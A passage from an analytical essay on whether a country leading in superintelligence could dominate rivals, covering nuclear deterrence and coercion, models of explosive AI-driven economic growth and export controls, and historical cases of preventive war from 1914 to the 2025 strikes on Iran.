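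A country might also attack a rival's AI project early because it feared such a breakthrough. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis.

### Power over a rival that can still retaliate

Fearon's argument is strongest against invasion and applies less to how far a country with a superintelligence could push a rival without invading it. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes how a country might take power from a rival in small steps, none of them worth fighting a nuclear war over, or use AI to persuade the rival's leaders not to retaliate. The country might first demand a disputed island, then access to a market, then a limit on the rival's own AI.

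Fearon's auction allows for this. He accepts that the balance of interests could let a country with better AI take marginal territory even from a nuclear power, but he rules out easy victory on matters the rival considers vital. The rival could refuse further concessions once it saw where they were leading, but it might see this too late, or disagree with its allies about which concession was the last it could safely make.

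The record of coercion is somewhat reassuring. Winter-Levy calls attempts to coerce nuclear-armed states with sanctions, propaganda and hacking "extremely mixed, to put it very generally". The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years and did not use that monopoly to rule the world. But these attempts at coercion relied on human diplomats and ordinary hackers, not a superintelligence. Fearon dismisses as fanciful the idea that an AI could quickly win over huge majorities to whatever its owner wanted. It is less far-fetched that an AI could reliably mislead a dozen leaders during a crisis, and that might be enough for coercion to succeed.

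Pimpale thinks a country that could carry out a disarming strike would have enormous leverage even if it never attacked, because it could credibly threaten to win almost any war. But it would have this leverage only if its rivals believed it could carry out the strike. The country could not prove this ability with a test, and a government that doubted it might defy the threat.

### Countries without nuclear weapons

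Fearon's main argument relies on nuclear weapons, and 184 of the 193 members of the United Nations have none of their own. He accepts that AI could make armies much better at seizing territory from these countries. Adopting drones early helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. The Gulf War is a fair comparison for countries without nuclear weapons, and Aschenbrenner's claim is much more convincing for them than for nuclear powers.

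The advantage might not come quickly. Fearon points out that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, training and thousands of decisions by people who disagree. He also guesses that once several countries have AGI, it will favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground where better sensors can find them. A small country with good drones could therefore inflict heavy losses on an invader, as Ukraine has done. Good drones would help less against a country whose AI could disable the defender's drones and communications while protecting its own.

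Many of these countries rely on a nuclear-armed ally. The United States protects Japan and Germany against Russia and China. That protection would still have some value if China got a superintelligence first, but none if the United States were the country threatening them. Even against China, an American president would have to decide whether defending an ally was worth risking American cities, and China might doubt that the president would take that risk.

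Victory in battle would not give the winner control of the defeated country. The United States had far better technology than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan, but it lost both wars after years of trying to impose its will. Aschenbrenner expects robots to be able to police a dictator's own population, and they might also be able to hold a conquered country. Without them, a conqueror would need soldiers and local officials, who could refuse its orders.

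## Could the leader win by economic growth alone?

A country that led in AI might be able to outgrow the rest of the world without attacking anyone. Its growth would have to keep accelerating, which most economists doubt. It would also have to stop other countries from copying its technology, which England tried and failed to do during the industrial revolution.

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, makes the argument in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He calls it speculative and leaves aside whether rivals would use force to stop the leader.

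### How a larger economy could pull away

Large economies today do not grow faster than smaller ones just because they are large. If American output is eight times Britain's and both grow at 3% a year, it will still be eight times Britain's in a century.

A country cannot spend its extra output on more workers. It can build more machines, but each new machine adds less if nobody is available to run it. If AI and robots could do nearly all mental and physical work, a country could spend its extra output on more of them, and they would produce more output to spend on still more. They would also do research, which would make each robot more productive. Davidson expects growth to become superexponential under these conditions, meaning the percentage growth rate would rise over time.

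He illustrates this with an equation:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k Y0 t)

Y0 is an economy's output today, Y(t) is its output after t years, and k is a constant for how strongly output feeds back into growth. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate.

Suppose the leader produces 60 units, the rest of the world produces 40, and k is 0.001 a year.

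| Years | Leader's output | Rest of the world's output | Leader's share | Leader's yearly growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 6% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% | 15% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% | 60% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% | 150% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% | 600% |

Two months later, the model gives the leader infinite output, which no economy can produce. Shortages of land or energy, or the time it takes to build a factory, would slow growth before then. The leader also gains most of its extra share in the last few years before that point, when the equation is least reliable. If growth stopped accelerating after ten years, the leader's share would be only 69%.

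The rest of the world follows the same path about eight years later. As with a lead in AI research, a fixed delay becomes a larger gap as growth speeds up. By Davidson's figures, a country with an economy 50% larger than its rival's is 14 years ahead at today's 3% growth. Once both economies double every two years, a 14-year lead equals seven doublings, so the leader's economy is 128 times as large as its rival's.

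### Trade and suppliers

In the equation, each economy grows alone, but countries that trade with one another grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the rest of the world formed a single trading bloc, the US share would fall to less than 5% after 12 years under the same equation. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

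Davidson thinks a lead in AI could take the United States past half of world output. Between 1500 and 1900, Britain's share rose eightfold, from 1% to 8%. An eightfold rise in the American share would give an impossible 200%, so he instead multiplies the ratio of American output to everyone else's by eight. That ratio is now 1 to 3. It would become 8 to 3, and the United States would produce 73% of the total, which he rounds to about 70%. The same calculation takes China from 20% to two-thirds.

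The arithmetic is right, but Britain's rise is a loose comparison. It took 400 years, more than half of them before the industrial revolution. Even in 1900 Britain produced less than a tenth of the world's output, so its rise is no precedent for one country producing most of it. But a factor of three, rather than eight, would be enough to bring the United States to half of the world's output.

A bloc of countries could start with a majority of world output. Davidson's figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5%. The bloc would lose its majority if any member left, even Australia, the smallest.

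No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on printing machines from ASML, a Dutch company, and on many other suppliers around the world. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third, which would leave the leader's share of world output unchanged. He thinks a leader might accept the loss, because an economy that doubled every year, or even every week, would soon recover.

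His equation suggests that an early break would delay the leader much more. If the leader's output fell from 60 to 20 at the start, its growth rate would fall from 6% to 2%, and it would take 50 years instead of 17 to reach the point where the model fails. A real economy would recover faster because it would still have its factories and knowledge. The leader would probably do better to cut its ties gradually, as Davidson also suggests, but that would give other countries more time to copy its technology.

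### Copying and export controls

The objection Davidson finds most convincing is that followers could copy the leader's technology. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting technology that already existed. A follower can buy the leader's new robot and take it apart instead of having to invent its own.

To prevent this, the American government would have to block many of its own companies' most profitable sales. AI is most useful alongside workers, machines and raw materials, and most of those are abroad. In Davidson's example, American AI shows workers in Germany how to build better robots in German factories. Those robots then build the next generation there. If several American AI companies competed for the work, the German firms might keep most of the profit.

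He therefore expects technology to spread unless the leader makes a large, coordinated effort to stop it. A small group that had seized the American state might make that effort, using obedient AI to run the economy. The United States and its allies might also do so together to outgrow authoritarian countries.

Copying would protect followers less if the leader were far ahead in AI. Suppose the leader's technology improved 100 times as fast as usual, and engineers abroad needed a year to copy one of its robots. By the time they finished, the leader would have made a century of progress at the usual pace. Followers with good AI could copy much faster, so a lead of a few months would matter more for growth if an intelligence explosion turned it into a large gap in AI capability.

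Poorer countries could fall behind even if nobody kept the technology from them. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot that costs $50,000 a year and replaces one worker. It saves money in Seattle, where the worker earns $65,000, but not in Lilongwe, Malawi, where the worker earns $2,000. In the essay's central scenario, developing countries adopt AI ten years late, and after 25 years their average income is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay. But a country trying to produce most of the world's output must also outgrow rich countries, where wages are high and robots would pay for themselves quickly.

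A leader would most likely use export controls to hold those countries back. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Davidson thinks the most likely attempt to outgrow the world would come from the United States and its allies extending such controls.

England tried something similar when it banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, as Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) recount in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. People still smuggled out machines, blueprints and workers from the 1780s to the 1840s, and England repealed the bans once they were plainly futile.

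Chip controls should work better than that, because very few factories can make advanced chips and a datacentre needs thousands of these chips. But the controls do not stop ideas from spreading, and the best Chinese open-weight model is only months behind the leading models. Controls might matter more later, when a country would need huge numbers of chips to run its AI workforce as well as to train a good model.

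American policy also works against outgrowing other countries. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the industrial revolution, which let industrialising countries pull ahead of the rest, and describes a policy of seeking global dominance through technology exports. Selling AI abroad could make other countries depend on American companies, but it would also give them the technology that a country trying to outgrow them would need to keep at home.

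### Why allies might refuse

Countries might hesitate to join a bloc that planned to outgrow everyone else, because other members could later exclude them too. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal share of output. If 51 of them trade only with one another, they can outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on.

He replies that a shared belief in democracy might hold a bloc together, or that its members might use AI to make promises they could not break. This risk would be smaller for a single country, because its government could stop half the economy from breaking away.

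The appeal to shared beliefs is weak in the American case. The United States produces 25% of world output, and its bloc as a whole produces 50.5%. If the share produced outside the bloc fell to almost nothing, the United States would produce nearly half of the world's output, and a small extra gain from AI would let it produce more than all its allies combined. A careful Japanese or German government would therefore want more than a promise before joining.

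Even producing 99% of world output would not by itself let the leader give orders to a nuclear power, though the leader might eventually be able to pay for the weapons needed for a disarming strike.

### Resources in space

A lead in output would shrink if the leader reached the limits of technology and stopped growing, because followers would later reach the same limits. Davidson suggests that the leader could make its lead permanent by taking resources that nobody owns yet, especially sunlight. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. Collecting the rest might raise output about a billionfold, if there were enough raw materials.

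Expanding into space might not make the leader dominant. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the new resources, leaving its share unchanged. To get more, it would need an advantage from arriving first, and Davidson does not know whether there would be one. But if it already had 90% of world output, even a proportional share would keep it at 90% after everyone else had caught up in technology. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming territory in space, but other countries could hardly enforce it if only the leader could get there.

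Fast growth could make space important soon. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, people have built on about 1.5 million of Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If output per square kilometre stayed the same, an economy growing 30% a year would cover the rest in 16 years.

### Could one company do it?

Davidson thinks a single company is less likely than a country to outgrow the world, but still finds the idea "strikingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get one by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its rivals.

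The leading company would then need more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories and machines, before another company caught up. The world has about $400 trillion of it, far too much to buy. But suppose the company had $1 trillion of robots and factories that could build copies of themselves. If they doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months.

Monthly doubling is an extreme assumption. Davidson estimates about one doubling a year for the period just after AGI. At that rate the company would have $1.7 trillion after nine months, and would need almost nine years to pass $400 trillion even if nobody else built anything. He later decided he should have used the growth rate after an intelligence explosion, when better AI might design robots that multiply faster, and he became less sceptical that the leader could win by growth alone.

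A company could refuse any sale that would help others copy its technology, which is harder for a country full of competing firms. But it would need land, power and permits for an enormous number of factories, and its government would have strong reasons to intervene. Winning by growth alone is therefore much less plausible for a company than for a country.

### Would growth explode?

All these routes require far faster growth than any rich country has sustained. Economists who study the question usually call growth explosive if world output rises by at least 30% a year, about ten times today's rate.

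Erdil and Besiroglu explain why AI might make economic growth keep accelerating. Past American data suggest that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25%. If doubling all workers and machines raised output by 60%, the two effects together would double output. Above 60%, output would grow faster than the workers and machines that produce it, so each round of reinvestment would bring faster growth than the last. This doesn't happen today because investment can't double the number of human workers, as it might with AI.

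They also estimate that explosive growth could happen without any new technology if an AI worker cost $15,000 and the economy reinvested 20% of its output. The $15,000 depends on a guess about how much computing the human brain does. If that guess were ten times higher, an AI worker would cost $150,000 and explosive growth would be unlikely at 2023 prices. The estimate also leaves out the cost of robots.

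Erdil and Besiroglu then weigh nine objections. They think it unlikely that regulation, shortages of land, energy or capital, slow automation, or unreliable AI would prevent explosive growth, or that official statistics would miss it. They think four other obstacles are very unlikely to prevent it: research that gets harder than expected, people's preference for human service, physical limits, and whatever kept earlier inventions such as electricity from speeding up growth.

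Even so, Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth this century at only about even if AGI arrives. Objections that are each unlikely to be right can still add up to substantial doubt. If nine independent objections each had a 10% chance of being right, there would be a 61% chance that at least one was. Erdil and Besiroglu think the objections are linked, which would make that chance lower.

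The economist Benjamin Jones is more sceptical in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, his review of a 2021 report by Davidson. Davidson argued that growth had already risen tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, so another tenfold rise was conceivable. Jones objects that the ratio depends on the starting point. If growth was once 0.03%, it has risen a hundredfold, and by the same reasoning another hundredfold rise, to 300%, would be conceivable. Davidson answered that an economist in 1600 could have dismissed 3% growth in the same way. The reply is fair, but it shows only that we can't rule out explosive growth from history.

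Jones's better argument is that bottlenecks limit growth. As some goods become plentiful, the things people still want and cannot easily get more of hold the economy back. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine. Such machines have made food so cheap that agriculture has shrunk from about half of the economy to a couple of percent, and further progress in farming hardly affects total output. Self-driving cars would save drivers' wages, but adding more of them would not get anyone across town faster.

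As in AI research, how much bottlenecks matter depends on the substitution parameter ρ. Jones calculates that if AI did half of all tasks infinitely well, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson gets a fourfold rise from the same assumption because he sets ρ at −0.5, while Jones's result implies a ρ of about −1.7. The share of tasks left to people matters just as much. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula implies that output could rise a hundredfold if AI did 90% of tasks, ρ were −1 and workers moved into the remaining tasks.

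Jones also expects the people who would lose from such rapid change, including pilots and airline owners, to fight it. But he concedes that a decade of 30% growth is more plausible than a century of it, and a decade could be enough for the leader. If the United States grew by 30% a year for ten years while everyone else grew by 3%, its share of world output would rise from 25% to 77%. Even 10% growth would take it to 55% after 20 years. The harder condition to meet is that everyone else stays at 3%, because they could copy the leader.

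### Forecasts and growth in 2026

Forecasts from newer models still differ enormously. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models an economy full of "weak links", tasks that hold back everything else until machines can do them too. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to improve like the computer industry, income in the model becomes infinite around 2060. These results are preliminary and rely on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks firms automated in the past.

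*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds much faster growth. In its simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the speed of automation. Past data are a poor guide to that speed because no earlier machine could do most kinds of mental work.

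Most economists expect much slower growth than in either explosion. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026 for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They expected American growth of about 2.5% a year, or 3.5% by 2050 if AI progressed rapidly. In the rapid case, their 80% range for 2050 ran from 1% to 7%. Even if America grew by 7% a year for 25 years and everyone else grew by 3%, its share of world output would rise only to 46%. These economists may be underestimating AI, but if they are roughly right, no country will produce more than the rest of the world combined by 2050.

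The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). That is above the average of 3.1% since 1947, but growth was only 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025. These latest figures don't settle whether the leader could win by economic growth alone, because single quarters vary a lot.

Much of AI's recent boost to US growth comes from building datacentres. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the government's first estimate for the quarter. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) points out that the country imported much of this equipment, so the net contribution to growth was smaller. This spending shows that investors expect AI to be valuable, but it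 is not yet evidence of the feedback in Davidson's argument, in which AI workers produce the output that pays for more AI workers.

A leader might also gain the power to threaten others long before it could outgrow them. Charles Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its dangers sooner. An economy needs nearly all its links to improve before it can grow much faster, but an attacker can do great harm by breaking only one, such as the financial system.

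## Have states gone to war over smaller advantages?

States have sometimes gone to war because they expected a rival to become stronger, but much more often they have let the rival grow. Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 fought partly because they feared falling behind. American officials discussed attacking the Soviet Union and China for similar reasons, but the United States attacked neither. None of these governments faced a rival with a superintelligence, so their choices are only a rough guide to what a government facing one would do.

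### Why a declining state might attack

In a preventive war, a state attacks now because it expects its rival to be stronger later, whereas a pre-emptive attack responds to an attack that seems imminent. The historian A. J. P. Taylor believed that "every war between the Great Powers" from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon quotes Taylor and asks why the two sides don't make a deal instead. War is expensive, so some division of what they are fighting over would leave both better off.

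Fearon's answer is the commitment problem. A rising power cannot guarantee that it won't use its future strength. It might sincerely promise to leave its neighbour alone, but once it had the larger army, no court could enforce the promise. The declining state may attack even if it doesn't expect an invasion, because it fears the peace it would otherwise have to accept. Fearon gives the example of the Gulf War of 1991. Even if Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would never have invaded the United States, but it could have used its control of oil to pressure Washington.

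Suppose two states dispute a territory that is worth 1 to its holder in each of two periods. The declining state has a 60% chance of winning a war now, and the winner would hold the territory in both periods. The declining state would lose 0.1 from the fighting itself, so war now is worth 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1 to it.

To prevent the war, the rising state could give up the whole territory, worth 1, in the first period. In the second period, it would offer only as much as the declining state could then get by fighting. If the declining state's chance of winning had dropped by 0.2, to 0.4, that offer would be 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Peace could then be worth 1.3 in total, so the declining state would choose it. If its chance had dropped by 0.5, to 0.1, it would get nothing in the second period. Peace would then be worth at most 1.0, so the declining state would fight now.

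| Fall in chance of winning | Cost of war | Value of war now | Most that peace can be worth | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | Peace |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | War |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 | Peace |

In the second row, both sides would do better with a deal than with war. If war also costs the rising state 0.1, war now is worth 0.7 to it. If the declining state kept 60% of the territory in both periods, it would get 1.2 and the rising state 0.8, which is more than either could expect from war. But in the second period, the rising state could get 0.8 by fighting instead of the 0.4 it had agreed to. Both sides know this in advance, so the deal fails even though neither is wrong about the other's strength or intentions.

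The third row shows why the cost of war matters so much. In this example, any cost above 0.2 prevents war, no matter how far the declining state's chance of winning will fall.

The speed of the decline also matters. Suppose the territory is at stake for four periods and everything else is the same. War now is worth 2.3 to the declining state. If its chance of winning drops from 0.6 to 0.1 after the first period and stays there, peace is worth at most 1.2, so it fights. If its chance instead falls to 0.5, then 0.35, then 0.1, peace can be worth 2.4, because the rising state has time to make concessions while the declining state is still strong enough to insist on them.

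*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives a general rule that war breaks out when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides would save by not fighting. In Powell's version of Fearon's model, the dispute goes on indefinitely and both states care almost as much about the future as about the present. The declining state then attacks if its chance of winning is about to fall by more than d / (1 − d), where d is the share of the stake that war would destroy. If war destroys 10% of the stake, a fall of just over 11 percentage points is enough. If it destroys 30%, the fall has to exceed about 43 points. If it destroys half, the fall would have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible.

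A nuclear war would destroy more than half of almost anything two great powers might be fighting over, so by this formula, no shift in power would justify starting one. An air raid on a single building destroys very little by comparison, and although it doesn't settle the whole dispute, it may delay the shift.

In these models, each state knows what the other wants. *Hedging for Better Bets* (2019) instead models a declining state that does not know whether its rising rival's aims conflict with its own. It can contain the rival in limited ways, such as by forming new alliances, so that a hostile rival gains less by pretending to be friendly. Cooperation is then better evidence of good intentions, which can prevent war even when power shifts a great deal. Preventive war remains rational in this model only if the declining state knows that the rising state's aims are incompatible with its own.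 A government that openly sought sole control of superintelligence would come close to meeting that condition.

### Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941

In 1914, German leaders feared the Russian army's large expansion, which was due to be complete by about 1917. That spring, according to Foreign Secretary Gottlieb von Jagow, the chief of the general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, said Germany should fight while it still had a chance of winning.

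Fearon points out that a stronger Russia could have harmed Germany without invading it, by supporting the Slavs in the Balkans more aggressively and so endangering Austria-Hungary, Germany's main ally. Russia might have wanted to avoid a war by promising restraint, but Austria-Hungary could not have held it to the promise later.

The fear of Russia probably did not cause the war by itself. Fearon notes that German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would let Austria crush Serbia. They did not believe Russia's warning that it would not, because a bluffing state would give the same warning. Jagow had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". German leaders also did not want to look like aggressors, and Levy notes in *Preventive War* that they insisted on letting Russia mobilise first. The fear of decline made them more willing to risk a crisis, and the war that followed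 ended in Germany's defeat four years later.

Japan's decline would have been faster. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, the United States froze Japan's assets and soon stopped selling it oil. Japan had bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States and had about two years' supply in storage. Congress had also ordered an enormous new fleet in 1940. Japan's navy was about 70% as strong as America's in late 1941, and its planners expected it to be only about 30% as strong by 1944.

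Japan's prime minister, General Hideki Tojo, told a conference with the emperor in November 1941 that the country would become a "third-class nation" in two or three years if it did nothing. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor a month later and surrendered in 1945 with many of its cities in ruins.

Few Japanese leaders believed they could conquer the United States. They hoped for quick victories followed by a settlement. In the worked example, a state with such poor odds would not fight, because its rival would first offer it the whole territory. The United States instead demanded that Japan withdraw from China, so peace was worth much less to Japan than in the example. Washington meant the embargo to restrain Japan, but it also gave Japan a deadline. A country that expects export controls to leave it permanently behind in AI might reason the same way, though computer chips are not yet as essential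 to an army as oil was to the Japanese navy.

### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. Its leaders expected to lose this advantage, which gave them a motive for preventive war. According to *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study for the US Department of Defense, the philosopher Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill both expressed the reasoning for threatening or attacking the Soviet Union first. Gian Gentile writes that the idea of preventive war became widespread in the American military and influenced planning. Officers often hinted at it rather than proposing it openly, because Americans were averse to striking first.

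The United States did not attack the Soviet Union or use its nuclear monopoly to conquer anyone. *Historical Trends on Preemption* considers moral aversion to starting a war the most important reason. That aversion probably mattered, but attacking would also have been a poor plan. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948, while the Soviet army might have been able to overrun much of western Europe. In 1948 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, asked a committee how well an atomic bombing campaign would work. According to David Holloway, the committee reported in May 1949 that hitting seventy Soviet cities with atomic bombs would not defeat the Soviet Union.

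The American nuclear monopoly did not make other countries obedient. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin for almost a year during it, and the Americans responded by flying in food and coal. *Additional Cases*, an appendix to a book by the political scientist Paul Avey, reports sixteen wars in which only one side had nuclear weapons, including the wars in Vietnam and the Falklands. Argentina started the Falklands war by seizing the islands from Britain, because it did not expect Britain to use its nuclear weapons over so small a stake.

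The argument for attacking the Soviet Union became more urgent after it tested its first atomic bomb. The historian Marc Trachtenberg's article *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89) is named for the idea that America's lead was losing its value and might have to be used soon. He found that preventive war had more support in the American government than historians had supposed. In August 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to compel peace, and the government disowned his speech.

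By then the United States had nearly 300 bombs, and Soviet bombers could reach American cities only on one-way flights. But Paul Nitze, an official drafting a new national strategy, thought the prospect of war was "considerably greater" in early 1950 than in the previous autumn, according to *NSC-68*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*. His team still rejected a preventive war in its strategy paper, arguing that a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans and that atomic bombs alone would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender.

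In 1953, when the United States had more than a thousand nuclear weapons, President Eisenhower wondered in a memo whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best available moment. His administration formally ruled out preventive war the following year.

This restraint is reassuring because it lasted through two presidencies and a war in Korea. But the weakness of the early arsenal explains much of it, particularly before 1949. The moral explanation matters more for the 1950s, when an attack would have been far more destructive. A government with a superintelligence might not face the same practical limits, and if it could disable a rival's weapons without burning seventy cities, its leaders might also find an attack easier to justify.

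### China's bomb

The United States again considered using force as China approached its first nuclear test. One of President Kennedy's advisers recalled that Kennedy thought the test was "likely to be historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to show that his administration did much more than talk about preventing the test.

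Kennedy first hoped the Soviet Union would help stop China's nuclear program. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, showed no interest when Kennedy raised the subject in June 1961, and the Soviet ambassador avoided it at a lunch in May 1963. Kennedy also mused about sending "kind of an anonymous airplane" to destroy China's nuclear plants.

*The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) describes an April 1963 study in which the Joint Chiefs listed ways to make China accept a ban on nuclear tests, from diplomatic pressure to nuclear attacks on its weapons plants. The Joint Chiefs saw no guarantee that any of them would work. Later that year, American officials discussed the Chinese programme with Taiwan's intelligence chief, and the CIA and Pentagon considered a raid by Taiwanese commandos.

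Robert Johnson, a State Department official, concluded in late 1963 that a Chinese bomb would not greatly threaten American interests or change the balance of power in East Asia. The United States also could not be sure of finding every plant, China could rebuild whatever it lost, and an unprovoked attack would do heavy political damage.

In September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's advisers recommended against a unilateral US attack on China's nuclear facilities but remained open to joint action with the Soviet Union, which still did not want it. Johnson also faced an election in November. China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October.

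The test showed how little American intelligence had understood about the programme, despite spy planes and satellites. Analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, but China used uranium. The day before the test, they had estimated that it would come within six to eight months. Some later forecasts were further off. In 1965, naval intelligence thought China was a few years away from being able to launch missiles from submarines, but China did not do this even in a test until the early 1980s.

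The bomb did not lead China to attack its neighbours on the scale Kennedy had feared, although China did invade Vietnam in 1979, fifteen years after its first nuclear test. Burr and Richelson think an American strike would undoubtedly have done more harm than good.

By Powell's rule, the United States had little reason to attack. It already had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, so one Chinese bomb hardly changed its chance of winning a war. Kennedy seems to have reacted to the prospect of a Chinese bomb before anyone had worked out how much it would change. A government alarmed by a rival's AI could easily make the same mistake and leave less time for somebody like Robert Johnson to correct it.

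### Osirak and the programmes that nobody attacked

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor that France had supplied to Iraq. The Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that if Israel had stood by, Saddam Hussein would have built several bombs and "another Holocaust would have happened in the history of the Jewish people". Fuhrmann points out in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that the reactor was officially civilian and open to international inspectors, but this did not reassure Israel.

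The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, and did not lead to a wider war. France refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme afterwards, but Iraq continued its nuclear work at other sites, many of them secret. During the Gulf War ten years later, American bombers missed some plants because the United States did not know they existed or where they were.

Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen times since 1941 when someone targeted the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. Most were part of wars already under way. British commandos and Allied bombers attacked a heavy water plant in occupied Norway during the Second World War, and Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) found only two peacetime strikes, Israel's on Osirak and its 2007 raid on a Syrian reactor. Such attacks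 have been rare, given that about thirty countries have explored or pursued nuclear weapons since 1945.

Governments have come close to attacking nuclear programmes more often than they have attacked them. Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, approved a raid on a Pakistani enrichment plant in the 1980s but called it off at the last minute. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help attack a South African plant, but the Americans were not interested. In 1994 the United States was prepared to risk a war over North Korea's nuclear programme, according to William Perry, its defence secretary at the time, but it reached a diplomatic agreement instead.

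*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) examines which nuclear programmes other states attacked or seriously considered attacking between 1941 and 2000. States were more likely to attack or seriously consider attacking if they had already fought the country seeking the bomb, if that country was highly autocratic, or if the two countries' foreign policies conflicted. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter attackers.

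That last finding is surprising, because Fuhrmann describes several governments that held back for those reasons. Indian officials feared condemnation, and American officials thought the consequences of striking China and North Korea would be too severe. The discrepancy may be partly because the statistics combine attacks with plans that governments seriously considered and then abandoned. The prospect of severe consequences may not stop a government from drawing up a plan, but it can still stop the government from carrying it out.

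Hostility matters at least as much as the size of the advantage. Nobody seriously considered bombing Britain's nuclear plants in the early 1950s to keep it from getting the bomb, although a British bomb was at least as powerful as a Chinese one. An American lead in AI would therefore worry China much more than Japan, at least while Japan trusted the United States. If Japan later lost that trust, it might already be too weak to respond.

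### Attacking without proof

The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003 partly because it believed Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons and trying to build nuclear ones. President Bush had argued in October 2002 that America could not wait for final proof, which might come as a mushroom cloud. American inspectors searched Iraq after the invasion and found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. The war and the violence that followed killed about 4,500 American soldiers and well over 100,000 Iraqis.

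In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) explain how a state could rationally make such a mistake. They argue that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments rather than economic growth. If a rival can see an investment perfectly, it can deter the investment by threatening war, and peace prevails. If the investment might stay hidden, a state may try to finish a new weapon before anyone notices. Its rivals know this and may attack without conclusive evidence. They can therefore end up attacking an innocent state because it cannot prove that it isn't secretly building a weapon.

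Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 shows why a state may not want to reveal its strength. Fearon recounts that Russia expected to win easily and refused to compromise, while the Japanese chief of staff estimated an even chance of victory if Japan attacked at once. Russia might have compromised had it known how good Japan's army and war plans were. But Japan couldn't explain how it would win without making victory less likely, and Russia would not have believed boasts without evidence. A state with a secret AI capability would have the same difficulty, since showing a rival how its defences could be disabled would help the rival repair them.

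Iran has a visible nuclear programme, but its intentions are uncertain. In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than news coverage implied, because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly and Iran had spread its nuclear work over several sites and could rebuild them. Israel and Iran did fight directly in 2024, when they fired missiles at each other.

On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, scientists and military commanders. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said Iran could produce a nuclear weapon within months. American intelligence agencies had judged in March that Iran was not building one, though it had enough highly enriched uranium for several bombs if it enriched it further. The United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, and a ceasefire began on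 24 June.

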